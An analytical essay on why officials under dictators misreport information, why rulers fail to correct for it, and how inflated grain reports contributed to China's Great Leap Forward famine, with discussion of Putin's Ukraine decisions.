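Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people lie. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, gave people a task without monitoring their performance. Those randomly assigned to competitive schemes were more dishonest. When participants could choose their scheme, the more dishonest ones chose competition more often. If officials behave similarly, fierce competition for posts will tempt honest people to lie and also attract people who lie readily. Running a province is very different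 from a laboratory task, though, so the experiment cannot show how large either effect would be among officials.

Whether an adviser lies may depend on whether he is already in favour. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, analyse two advisers competing for one client's attention. The rational strategy for an adviser is to tell the truth when the client favours him and to lie when the client ignores him. This suggests that some of the boldest claims at a court will come from people the ruler neglects. But rivalry does not always distort reports. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, find that two competing experts can pass on everything they know if they start with equal reputations.

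Rivalry differs most from simple ambition when officials can see each other's claims. Suppose the ruler rewards whichever county official reports the largest harvest. Once one official claims 120 units, another who honestly reports 110 looks half-hearted, and a third must claim at least 130 to stand out. Each exaggerated claim raises the figure officials must report to seem loyal, even if the ruler hasn't asked for more.

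The political scientist Xavier Márquez calls this escalation in praise "flattery inflation". On his blog, Abandoned Footnotes, he explains that if the rewards or punishments are large enough, opportunists and frightened people will imitate the loyal. Xenophon's Hiero complained of this too. Once everybody uses a form of praise, it no longer distinguishes anyone, so people who want to stand out need something stronger. Inside Story, an online magazine, applies Márquez's idea to Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, whose admirers commonly compared him with God.

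### Fear

A frightened subordinate may prefer to say nothing. Management researchers study a mild version of this called the hierarchical mum effect, in which subordinates who are reluctant to disagree with a supervisor keep quiet or equivocate (Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley, *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*). *Can we talk?* (2021), which surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation, suggests that a good relationship between employees and their managers reduces the problem. These employees might have feared an awkward conversation or a poor appraisal, whereas an official under a harsh ruler may fear for his career or his life.

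Fear of looking disloyal can silence loyal people as well. Cheng and Reshidi discuss a 2001 model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser suppresses information because he does not want his superior to think he is biased. In a dictatorship, an official who sincerely supports the ruler may keep quiet about a failed harvest because the ruler's enemies are talking about it.

Subordinates can stay silent about bad news only if they don't have to report on it. A general can avoid mentioning that his tanks won't start, but a county secretary has to write some number on the harvest form. Suppose the ruler punishes anyone who misses a target. The penalty is 10 for admitting a shortfall and 30 for a lie that an inspector exposes, which happens one time in five. The average penalty for lying is therefore 6, so the secretary reports that he met the target.

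If the ruler becomes twice as harsh about everything, the secretary is no more honest, because his expected punishment rises to 20 for telling the truth and 12 for lying. He would tell the truth if the chance of exposure rose above one in three, or if the ruler punished lying severely enough without also becoming harsher about missed targets.

Frightened officials may also report figures well beyond the target to prove their loyalty. In the Great Leap Forward, officials had seen the Party purge colleagues who doubted its policies, so a cautious estimate could look suspicious. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in *The Real Inflation Crisis* (2021), argues that absurd and humiliating claims suit this purpose because a follower who is willing to damage his own reputation and harm other people gives the leader a reason to believe in his loyalty. An official who is proving his loyalty may therefore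 do better with a figure that nobody could believe than with the plausible one he would need to deceive the ruler.

Such displays are still unreliable evidence of loyalty. Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020) argue that joining in a cult of personality is psychologically hard for people who have to falsify their preferences. It is easier for people who are loyal to the regime, but also for people who are unscrupulous. A ruler who promotes whoever praises him most extravagantly may therefore get either a believer or someone who would praise the next ruler in the same way.

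### Telling the motives apart

Most officials probably have several of these motives at once, but each one would distort a set of figures in its own way. The table shows what three counties might report to a ruler who expects a harvest of 150 from each. It is an illustration with invented numbers, based on these assumptions:

- **Conformity:** each official moves the figure 60% of the way towards 150.
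- **Fear:** the ruler punishes any figure below 150, so officials who fell short report exactly 150.
- **Ambition:** the ruler rewards every extra tonne, so each official adds 50.
- **Rivalry:** the counties announce their harvests in order, and B and C each claim 10 more than the county before.

| County | Real harvest | Conformity | Fear | Ambition | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 162 | 180 | 230 | 180 |
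| B | 140 | 146 | 150 | 190 | 190 |
| C | 100 | 130 | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 420 | 438 | 480 | 570 | 570 |

When officials conform, they lower the best figure and raise the worst. The total is nearly right, but the ruler would not realise how badly county C has done. When officials act out of fear, county A's figure is unchanged and a suspicious number of reports are exactly on target. An inspector could look for this pattern without visiting any fields.

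Ambition and rivalry produce the same total here, but only rivalry changes the order of the counties. When every official adds the same amount, the county with the best harvest still reports the most. Under rivalry, the order depends on who reported last, and in this example it is reversed. If the ruler then takes the most grain from the counties that report the largest harvests, he will take the most from those that actually harvested the least.

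## Why do rulers fail to see through false reports?

Rulers know that people flatter them, but they find it hard to tell how far each official is exaggerating, because the officials are afraid of them. A ruler who could tell would discount each report by the right amount, much as a buyer offers less because he assumes that the seller is overpraising his goods, and false reports would do him little harm. Rulers may also have chosen advisers who are too ill-informed to tell them the truth.

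### When discounting works

In the earlier example, an official found a harvest of 100, believed the ruler expected 200, and gave a weight of 0.6 to pleasing him, so he reported 160. A ruler who knows that the official had 200 in mind, and also knows the weight, can work backwards:

(160 − 0.6 × 200) / 0.4 = 100

Suppose instead that the ruler knows officials flatter him but thinks the weight is 0.3. He then infers a harvest of (160 − 0.3 × 200) / 0.7, or about 143. His correction is in the right direction but too small, so he still believes the harvest is 43% larger than it is. Mao Zedong made a similar error during the Great Leap Forward, when he discounted harvest figures only partially.

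If officials only echo the ruler, the weight on his expectation is 1. They report 200 after any harvest, so the ruler can't learn the true figure from their reports. Discounting becomes unreliable well before that point. Suppose the weight is 0.9 and the true harvest is 100. The official thinks the ruler expects 190, so he reports 181 (0.9 × 190 + 0.1 × 100). The ruler assumes the official had 200 in mind and infers a harvest of (181 − 180) / 0.1, which is 10. An error of 10 about what the official was thinking has made the ruler's estimate of the harvest too low by 90.

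Discounting can also make honest officials exaggerate. If an official truthfully reports a harvest of 160, the ruler reads the figure as 100. The official has to report 184 for the ruler to believe the true figure.

### Officials who exaggerate by different amounts

A ruler may know how much his officials exaggerate on average without knowing which of them do it. Suppose two provinces each report harvests of 160 units, and the ruler knows that one report is true and the other harvest was really 100, but not which is which. If he takes 30 off each figure, he gets the total right, at 260. He then collects 40% of the estimated 130, or 52, from each province, intending to leave each with 78. The honest official's province keeps 108 and the other keeps 48.

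The amount of exaggeration also changes with circumstances. Rob Lee, an analyst of the Russian military quoted in Charter 97's *Как генералы обманывают Путина* (2026), says that Russian commanders in Ukraine distort their reports because they receive unrealistic tasks and deadlines and fear removal if they fail. A commander with an easy task has little to hide. To correct for the exaggeration, the ruler would therefore have to know how unrealistic each of his orders was, but he presumably thought them reasonable when he gave them.

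A ruler can scale down a number he thinks is inflated, but some false reports contain no number. Russian military bloggers complain that commanders present small assaults and reconnaissance raids as the capture of whole settlements, according to 24 Канал's *Російські воєнкори обурені брехнею командування про фронт, яку Путін потім переказує США* (2026). A ruler who receives such a report has to decide whether to believe it.

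### Wishful thinking

To discount a report properly, a ruler has to consider that his own opinion may have caused the error, which is difficult if he holds that opinion sincerely. A ruler who is convinced that his farm policy will produce 200 may think an official who reports 160 is being timid. If five officials report figures close to 200, he may count these as five independent confirmations, though all five are repeating his own opinion.

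A ruler may also avoid people who would tell him something unpleasant. In August 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, visited Moscow to say that Russia's military and economic position was deteriorating and that it should make a deal over Ukraine. *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) reports that Putin had set aside time to meet him but dropped the plan after hearing what Ratcliffe had told Russian security chiefs. The story rests on one anonymous source close to the Kremlin. It is also weak evidence of wishful thinking, because Putin's own officials had already given him the message, and leaders sometimes refuse meetings as a bargaining tactic.

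### Lies that officials cannot take back

An official could tell the ruler how much he and his colleagues exaggerate, but he would have to contradict them and usually his own earlier reports. If he reported a harvest of 100 as 160 last year and reports an identical harvest honestly this year, he appears to have lost more than a third of the crop. He must either invent a disaster to explain the drop or admit the lie to a ruler who may punish him for it.

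The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze built a model on this idea. In Putkaradze's *The Dictator's Dilemma*, first posted in 2023, *v* is the gap between the country's real performance and the ruler's target, and is negative when the country falls short. The advisers' distortion is *e*. The ruler sees only *v* − *e* and takes it as the truth. Apart from random shocks such as bad weather, the two quantities change as follows:

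Change in *v* = *α*(*e* − *v*)

Change in *e* = −*k* × *g*(*e*, *v*)

Here *α* is how quickly the ruler's orders close the gap he sees, and *k* is how quickly advisers become corrupt. The function *g* grows with the size of the real gap, slows down once the lies are very large, and is never negative, so the distortion never shrinks.

If output is 20 below target and advisers hide 15 of this, the ruler sees a shortfall of only 5. With Putkaradze's values, he closes half the visible gap each month, while the advisers initially add 5% of the real gap to their distortion. Ignoring shocks and the eventual slowdown in the distortion's growth, the real shortfall is still almost 17 after two months, but the ruler sees output very slightly above target. He therefore eases off, real output falls further, and the advisers have more to hide.

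In Putkaradze's simulations, a new ruler with honest advisers cuts the real gap to roughly a tenth of its size in the first year. The gap then grows to several times its original size after 150 months. Averaging the answers of ten advisers doesn't help, because they all distort in the same direction.

He concludes that a dictator's early advantage is gone by the time a democracy would have changed its leader. This is partly circular, because he chose the value of *k* by assuming that corruption typically takes eight years, roughly two terms in office, and he gives no independent measurement of it.

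The result also depends on the assumption that lies never shrink. Putkaradze tried a version in which advisers can quietly reduce the distortion while the real gap is small, and the ruler mistakes the change for ordinary fluctuation. In many runs the country stayed close to target for 40 simulated years despite ten sudden shocks, though other runs still went out of control. So in this model, advisers who can correct small lies before they grow might save a ruler.

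Putkaradze's only historical test uses Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. He treats the official Soviet figures as the target and low Western estimates as the truth, then fits his curve to the difference. The fit is reasonable, but he chose the curve's parameters to match this one series and did not test them on another country or period. The fitted curve also starts with a distortion of nearly 10 million tonnes in 1924, when Stalin took power, although new advisers are supposed to start honest. More seriously, the official figures were also propaganda, so they may not match what Stalin believed.

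### Why an able adviser is more dangerous

Putkaradze's ruler could presumably dismiss his advisers and start again with honest ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why he might instead choose people who advise him badly. Gehlbach calls their *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off in autocracies. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, set out a more general version, which works as follows:

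1. The ruler faces a challenge and does not know whether he is vulnerable to it. He can take a costly precaution that is certain to save him. He falls only if he is vulnerable and does nothing.
2. He appoints an adviser to find out whether he is vulnerable. The more competent the adviser, the more often he is right.
3. An adviser who sees danger can report it and earn his salary. Or he can tell the ruler that all is well and hope for a reward from the challenger. Only he knows how large that reward would be.
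4. If he lies and the ruler was safe after all, the ruler finds out and punishes him.

A traitor's main risk is that he has misread the situation and betrayed a ruler who survives. A competent adviser rarely misreads it, so he needs a smaller bribe. The smallest reward that makes betrayal worthwhile is:

*R*\* = *w* + (*w* + *π*) × (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)

Here *w* is the adviser's salary, *π* is the punishment, *q* is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, and *θ* is the adviser's competence, the probability that he reads the situation correctly. The fraction at the end gives the odds that a danger he sees is a false alarm, and it shrinks as *θ* rises.

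Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, the salary is 1 and the punishment is 4. Possible rewards average 1.5, with small ones more common than large ones (an exponential distribution). The ruler can choose an adviser who is right 95% of the time or one who is right 80% of the time.

| | Able adviser | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| How sure he is when he sees danger | 83% | 50% |
| Smallest reward that buys him | 2.1 | 6.0 |
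| Chance that he lies when he sees danger | 25% | 2% |
| Chance that the ruler falls | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Chance that the ruler takes the precaution | 17% | 31% |

The ruler is safer with the mediocre adviser but wastes more effort on threats that do not exist. He should choose the mediocre adviser if losing power would be more than about nine times as bad for him as taking the precaution, and the able one otherwise. Egorov and Sonin prove that, in general, the more a ruler has to lose, the less competent the adviser he appoints.

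Most of the ruler's falls from power under the able adviser result from lies, while almost all of those under the mediocre one result from honest mistakes. The mediocre adviser already tells the ruler what he believes to be true, so the ruler cannot get better information by discounting his reports for his motives.

This adviser also has a different motive for lying from Prendergast's worker, who wants to please his boss. The adviser is deciding whether to help overthrow the ruler. The model therefore applies best to police chiefs and generals, whose information can keep a ruler in power, and less well to a county official reporting a harvest. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's creators called the 2011 version a "toy model", good for illustrating a point but often impractical for precise forecasts.

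Egorov and Sonin cite five studies that find a loyalty-competence trade-off in different settings, including one by Bai and Zhou (2019) on Mao's last years. Evidence that rulers pass over able people supports the trade-off but doesn't establish why they do it. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, attributes the preference for incompetent people to their poor prospects elsewhere, which give them more reason to keep the present ruler in office. Not every model requires the ruler to choose between loyalty and competence. In McMahon and Slantchev (2015), as Egorov and Sonin describe it, the ruler appoints the most competent general and controls him by keeping him short of money.

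### Degenerate autocracy

The 2026 theory also addresses why some rulers have more to lose than others. The winner of a power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. Execution removes a rival who might return and may give the winner a period without challenge, but it also gives him a reputation for killing opponents.

With that reputation, the ruler can expect to die if he falls, because a challenger who overthrows him will not risk sparing someone who would kill the challenger on returning to power. He also has no clean record left to protect, so he executes every later rival. In the illustration above, suppose that a fall would have harmed him 7 times as much as the precaution when he could still hope to retire or return, and would harm him 12 times as much now. He then replaces the able adviser with the mediocre one. Egorov and Sonin call the result a "degenerate autocracy", in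 which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other.

A ruler may spare his rivals if he expects his successors to spare anyone who has never executed a rival. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once and General Santa Anna returned at least five times. But if everyone expects to be executed whatever they do, a ruler gains nothing by showing mercy, so a repressive pattern is always possible in the model. Natural deaths do not end this pattern, because each new ruler also expects execution. The model also allows mixed patterns, in which rivals may spare each other several times before one winner chooses execution. The run of executions that follows may stop if a ruler or rival who has executed someone dies naturally.

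This theory does not easily explain disastrous wars. Egorov and Sonin write that a less competent adviser makes a fatal mistake more likely, but in their equations a ruler with more to lose chooses the adviser who makes him less likely, or at least no more likely, to fall in any one struggle. In return, he accepts more unnecessary precautions. In the illustration, switching to the mediocre adviser raises the share of wrong decisions from 9% to 20%, entirely because of these precautions. Invading a neighbour looks like the opposite error. Egorov and Sonin account for such errors by arguing that incompetent advisers will also give bad advice on matters where the ruler's survival is not directly at stake. This is plausible, but it is not part of their mathematical model.

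Egorov and Sonin cite research finding that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their time in office. Putkaradze's model also predicts this, so the pattern is consistent with both explanations. The explanations differ on new appointments. Replacing an old team should improve the ruler's information, at least for a while, if lies simply accumulate, but should worsen it if he is replacing able people with loyal ones. Francisco Franco appointed competent economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, after two decades in power, which might seem to contradict Egorov and Sonin. They reply that repression had already fallen drastically.

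### The invasion of Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin's main example is Putin's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They write that he had come to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and had given senior posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the war. *The autocrat's intelligence paradox*, an article in the British Journal of Politics and International Relations, also presents the invasion as a case of mismanagement. It argues that autocrats often fail to use their intelligence services well in foreign policy, even though these services are large, powerful and kept close to them.

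Putin did hear at least one warning. Dmitry Kozak, a senior Kremlin official, told him at a meeting shortly before the invasion that it would be a disaster, and kept arguing with him alone afterward, according to a source in Hvylya's *Kozak tried to talk Putin out of war*. The television broadcast showed only Putin asking whether there were any other points of view, followed by silence. Kozak did not know at the time whether Putin was planning limited action in the Donbas or a full-scale war. Putin had also kept his plans from the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov.

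Kozak's story does not fit the models very well, because he did not lie and Putin, unlike the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's theory, did not follow the advice he received. The secrecy seems at least as important as the quality of the advisers, since even able and honest officials cannot point out what is wrong with a plan they have not seen.

Researchers also disagree about whether Putin's subordinates caused his mistake. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that the CIA and MI6 discovered his war plans but wrongly expected a swift Russian takeover. According to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, most military and Russia experts had overrated the Russian army, partly because they concentrated on its material strength. None of these people had any reason to flatter Putin, so fear and flattery are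 not needed to explain why he expected to win. His subordinates may still have contributed to his mistake, since Russian commanders could have known things about their own units that foreigners could not.

Another explanation starts from what Putin wanted. Johnson's Russia List's *What Led to Putin's Blunder in Ukraine?* emphasises his fear that Ukraine would "escape" to the West, and argues that one has to consider how much he valued each possible outcome. If he valued control of Ukraine highly enough, an accurate estimate of the costs might not have stopped him. Egorov and Sonin themselves mention that the United States badly underestimated the cost of occupying Iraq in 2003, so leaders who aren't dictators can also make this kind of mistake.

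The invasion is a weak test of the theory of degenerate autocracy because Egorov and Sonin built the theory partly to explain it. They also describe the evidence of a botched decision as anecdotal. The theory predicts that Putin's advisers became less competent as repression increased, but Egorov and Sonin do not measure whether this happened.

More evidence of false reports about the war has emerged since then. Charter 97 reports that at talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, Russian representatives said their army had captured half of the Donbas territory that Ukraine in fact still controlled, and President Zelensky responded with video from those places. A month earlier, even pro-Kremlin commentators had mocked the battlefield claims in a briefing with Putin, and some suggested that "psychiatrists" were needed to explain it (Quinn 2026, *Putin Brutally Mocked by His Own for Bogus War Briefing*).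 Corrections were therefore available in Russian from people who supported the war.

Putin may have believed the briefings. But according to 24 Канал, the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, says the Kremlin uses the invented gains in negotiations with the United States. That gives Putin a reason to repeat them even if he has correctly discounted the briefings.

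## How did false grain reports contribute to China's famine?

False grain reports contributed to the famine of 1959–1961 mainly by leading the state to take more grain from villages. Officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, their superiors set delivery quotas to match, and collectors took food that people needed to survive. The reports also encouraged the government to plant less grain. Harvests fell for several other reasons. Researchers have not settled how far officials lied out of fear and how far out of ambition.

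### The purge of 1957

In the months before June 1957, Mao Zedong encouraged people to criticise the Communist Party openly, a policy known as the Hundred Flowers. Educated people complained about repression, the lack of democracy and the haste of socialist reforms. Mao then turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the Party had branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" by the time the campaign ended in 1958. The victims lost their jobs and freedom, and the Party sent them to labour camps and collective farms.

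In 83 counties whose official local histories give a breakdown, government officials made up 60% of those labeled rightists on average. People were given the label mainly for criticizing official policies, especially the compulsory delivery of grain to the state. Officials who had kept their posts therefore knew what could happen to someone who questioned a grain figure. Even those who had no doubts could not feel safe, because local authorities often picked victims arbitrarily to fill a quota.

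Mao treated provincial leaders in much the same way. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan province, among those who lost their posts for being cautious about Mao's plans. Ke Qingshi, who strongly supported the plans, rose to the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Party. The plans became the Great Leap Forward, a campaign Mao launched in 1958 to rapidly increase farm and industrial output.

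### The contest in grain satellites

On 8 June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan announced a harvest of 2,015 jin of wheat per mu. A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare, so they were claiming 15 tonnes per hectare, when China's average grain yield was about 1.6 tonnes. Three days later another place claimed 2,394 jin, and the contest to report higher yields spread across the country. People called these claimed records grain satellites, or "sputniks". The table shows some of the records that Fan and colleagues list.

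| Date in 1958 | Crop | Province | Claimed yield (jin per mu) | Tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Wheat | Henan | 2,015 | 15 |
| 18 June | Wheat | Hubei | 4,353 | 33 |
| 30 June | Wheat | Hebei | 5,103 | 38 |
| 22 September | Wheat | Qinghai | 8,585 | 64 |
| 12 July | Rice | Fujian | 3,275 | 25 |
| 5 September | Rice | Guangdong | 60,437 | 453 |

The Guangdong claim amounts to 45 kilograms of rice per square metre of field. Anyone who had grown rice probably couldn't have believed it, but each new record had to beat the last.

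The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published the claims. Researchers He and Wu found 1,888 high-yield figures from 865 counties in the paper between 1954 and 1961, most of them from 1958 to 1960. Mao praised these claims, which he needed to silence colleagues who opposed his plans. So the same false figure could serve as both propaganda for newspaper readers and a report to the leadership.

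Officials also inflated the ordinary statistics they sent up through the counties and provinces. The National Bureau of Statistics could not correct the figures because it had no local offices of its own and relied on bureaus that local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever would please those leaders and to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later.

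Fan and colleagues compare the grain output that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with their real output, and find that all 22 exaggerated. Jilin, where heavy industry mattered more than grain, exaggerated the least, by 13.4%. Shandong overstated its harvest by 307.8%, reporting about four times what it had grown. Eleven provinces reported more than double their real output, including Sichuan, the most populous.

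The historical sociologist Andrew Walder, whom He and Wu cite, puts the nationwide exaggeration at 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. Small exaggerations at each of five levels, as in the earlier example, could have produced the 1958 figure, but the satellites suggest that some officials exaggerated much more.

### From reported harvest to quota

The state had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. Peasants kept some grain for food, seed and animal feed, paid their tax, and had to sell the surplus to the state at a price it set. These compulsory deliveries, called procurement, took nearly 30% of the harvest between 1953 and 1957. The state sold part of the grain back to villages short of food.

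False reports would have done less damage under the 1955 rules, under which the government estimated the normal yield of each piece of land from previous years and fixed the quota for three years. Peasants who grew more than expected did not have to sell more. In 1958 the government began to base quotas on the estimated harvest for the coming year, so an official who promised a huge crop also raised his area's quota.

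Officials had reason to give high harvest estimates even though these raised their grain quotas, because the extra grain came out of the peasants' food and the officials did not have to go hungry themselves. A low estimate could also get an official into trouble immediately, whereas he would not have to deliver the grain until after the harvest.

The central government told local officials to collect 80 to 90% of the surplus, which made the quota very sensitive to exaggerated harvest reports. Suppose a village of 1,000 people harvests 300 tonnes of grain. Planners allow it 200 tonnes for food, seed and animal feed, and take 80% of the rest. If officials report the harvest honestly, the surplus is 100 tonnes and the quota is 80, so the village keeps 220 tonnes.

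If they report 600 tonnes, the surplus on paper is 400 and the quota is 320. The village now owes 20 tonnes more than it has grown. Doubling the reported harvest quadruples the quota because the allowance for the village's own needs stays at 200 tonnes.

| Reported harvest (tonnes) | Exaggeration | Quota (tonnes) | Grain left per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | None | 80 | 220 kg |
| 369 | 23% | 135 | 165 kg |
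| 450 | 50% | 200 | 100 kg |
| 600 | 100% | 320 | None |

He and Wu use 165 kilograms a year as the subsistence level. This was the minimum official ration for city adults who did very little physical work, so it would barely have kept a farm worker from going hungry. In the example, an exaggeration of 23% is enough to reduce the village to that level. Of the 22 provinces, only Jilin exaggerated by less.

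### Hunger in the villages

Collectors could not take grain that did not exist, so many quotas must have gone unmet. But the state still took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, while output fell by 13%, according to figures that He and Wu quote. The state's share of the harvest therefore rose by about three-fifths. In the counties He and Wu studied, the grain left after procurement averaged less than 165 kilograms per person a year during the famine.

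When officials who had announced huge harvests could not deliver the grain, they accused the peasants of hiding it rather than admit that they had lied. Search parties ransacked homes, and officials detained and interrogated heads of households and withheld rations. Mao's purge of Peng Dehuai, the defence minister who criticised the false figures in 1959, gave officials another reason not to tell the truth.

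Some of the worst suffering was in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. Fan and colleagues report at least one million abnormal deaths there between October 1959 and April 1960, which they attribute to radical grain procurement and the persecution of peasants who resisted it. Local leaders tried to conceal the famine and stop refugees from leaving, which made it harder for people who had lost their grain to look for food elsewhere.

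The provinces that overstated their harvests most did not always have the most deaths. Sichuan, Guizhou and Anhui were among the worst affected, with excess death rates of 5 to 10%, but Guizhou had overstated its 1958 harvest by only 71%. Yunnan and Guangdong had overstated theirs by 215% and 192%, and neither is among the nine provinces that Fan and colleagues list as the hardest hit. They find that the famine was concentrated in provinces that had previously sent a lot of grain elsewhere and whose harvests then fell sharply. False reports seem to have been most dangerous where the state already took large amounts of grain.

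Estimates of how many people died in the famine vary widely, partly because researchers have to decide how many deaths the authorities never registered. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research that gives a range of 16 to 30 million. They also compare death rates with the 1955–1957 average and calculate about 1 million deaths for 1958, 4.1 million for 1959, 10.1 million for 1960 and 2.1 million for 1961, or about 17 million in total. He and Wu write that more than 30 million people died, roughly 5% of the population. *25. What was the Great Leap Forward?*, a chapter of popular economic history, also gives at least 30 million and cites estimates as high as 45 million.

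### Fear: the county evidence

He and Wu tested whether the Anti-Rightist Campaign had made officials take too much grain. They searched the official histories of 2,062 county-level areas and found the number of purge victims for 1,389 of them, with an average of 180 per area. They compared how grain collection and death rates changed after 1957 in counties with many victims and counties with few.

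The changes were worse where the purge had been harsher. A county at the 25th percentile had 55 purge victims, and one at the 75th had 226. Moving from the first to the second raised the probability of over-extraction by 0.11. Over-extraction means that a county kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person, and its average probability during the Great Leap Forward was about one half. The same move raised famine mortality by about 8%, or from 26 to 28 deaths per thousand people in a famine year in the model, compared with a normal rate of between 10 and 13.

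Counties with harsher purges might have differed in other ways, so He and Wu checked whether the counties were already diverging before 1957 and found no sign of it. They also found that two earlier campaigns, one against supposed counterrevolutionaries and one against corruption, had no significant relationship with grain collection or deaths during the famine. Both campaigns had ended before the state introduced compulsory grain purchases, so officials had less reason to connect them with grain policy.

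The result was similar in counties that changed their secretary after the purge. This is evidence against the possibility that the same zealous secretaries ran harsh purges and later collected too much grain, without the purges causing the overcollection. He and Wu also used the 2000 census so they didn't rely only on reported deaths. Counties with more purge victims had smaller groups of people born during the famine, as one would expect if fewer babies were born there or more of them died.

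About a third of the counties have no victim count, partly because of censorship, and local histories probably understate the numbers they do give. He and Wu find no relationship between missing counts and famine death rates. When they estimate the missing counts from nearby counties, the effect on mortality more than doubles, which suggests that the 8% may be too low.

Their second method uses the civil war between the Communists and the Nationalists. The Communists controlled much of the north during the war but took the south only towards its end, in 1949. He and Wu suggest that counties south of the old military border kept more former Nationalist officials. These counties also suffered harsher purges in 1957–1958. The front had moved back and forth, so luck partly decided which side a county near the border ended up on. He and Wu therefore compared counties close to the border in seven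 provinces.

Counties just south of the boundary had about twice as many purge victims as those just north of it, and a death rate about 22% higher in 1960. The southern counties had kept more of their grain than the northern ones before the purge, but soon afterwards they kept less. This reversal is perhaps the most persuasive part of the comparison, because a permanent difference between the two sides, such as better soil, would not explain it.

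The size of the effect is harder to believe. If the purge explains the whole difference in deaths at the border, an increase from 55 to 226 victims raised mortality in 1960 by about 94%, not 8%. The margin of error is wide, but even its lower end is about 18%. Some of the gap may arise because the border comparison covers only the worst year and a small group of counties. Late Communist control may also have increased deaths in some other way. For example, former Nationalist officials may have felt that they had more to prove, however many of their colleagues the Party had purged. The border comparison supports the claim that purges increased deaths, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how much.

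He and Wu have much weaker evidence that the purge made officials lie. They tested whether the *People's Daily* was more likely to announce a high yield for counties with more victims. In a given year, a county with 226 victims was only about 2 percentage points more likely to have one announced than a county with 55. The result was statistically significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%, but it reached the 5% level when they counted victims per thousand people instead.

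So frightened officials may mainly have collected grain more ruthlessly, without exaggerating their harvests much more than other officials did. But the newspaper test may understate the effect of fear on lying, because quotas depended on the reports that counties sent to their superiors, and most of those never appeared in a national newspaper.

A purge can also change how a county behaves by replacing its officials with more enthusiastic ones. He and Wu doubt that this mattered much, because the number of victims averaged less than 8% of the number of Party members in a county, and the purge did not increase turnover among county secretaries. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects precisely with their data. These results come from a March 2025 draft. *Comparative Political Studies* published a later version, also called *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, online in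 February 2026.

### Ambition: a disputed finding

The best-known study of ambition in the famine has serious problems. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) looked at provincial leaders, not county leaders. Some were full members of the Party's Central Committee, and others were alternate members, one rank below. A blog post, *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011), summarizes why this difference might matter. The next step up for a full member was the Politburo, which had about 20 people and was very hard to enter without a long revolutionary record. Alternate members had a more realistic chance of promotion, and full membership brought much more power and privilege.

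Kung and Chen therefore expected alternate members to try harder than full members to impress Mao. They reported that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher than provinces under full members, and about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. They wrote that rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

These numbers are no longer safe to rely on. In 2023 the journal's editors issued an expression of concern, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (American Political Science Review, 2023), stating that the article may contain errors that make its "core findings unreliable". It may describe the statistical models behind some estimates inaccurately, and it may contain mistakes in compiling or calculating the indicators. Kung and Chen told the journal that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis.

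The editors refer readers to two 2014 papers that discuss the errors and how reliable the findings are. In one of them, Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao added a question mark to Kung and Chen's title and considered political loyalty as well as career incentives.

The other paper, Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), focused on leaders who ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership. These leaders should have been more alike in other respects, so a difference between them is more likely to result from membership itself. Kung found that the gap in procurement near the line was three times the average gap between all alternate and all full members. He suggests that Mao may have promoted some radical but lower-ranked full members shortly before the Great Leap Forward to encourage the others.

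This leaves the ambition theory plausible but weakly supported. Kung was defending a theory he had helped to create, and China had fewer than 30 provinces, so few of their leaders can have been close to the cutoff. The evidence on fear covers many more places and uses more than one method. But it does not refute the ambition theory, because a county secretary who feared a purge could have served under a provincial leader who wanted promotion. Both studies measure the grain that officials took more directly than they measure false reporting.

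### Why the harvest fell

False reports help explain why villages lost so much of their grain, but China also had less grain to share. Output fell by about 15% in 1959 and by slightly more in 1960. One reason was that the Great Leap Forward took workers away from farming. About 41 million people, or 21% of the agricultural workforce, left between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million of them went to work in iron, steel and other heavy industries in the countryside, and 16 million moved to cities.

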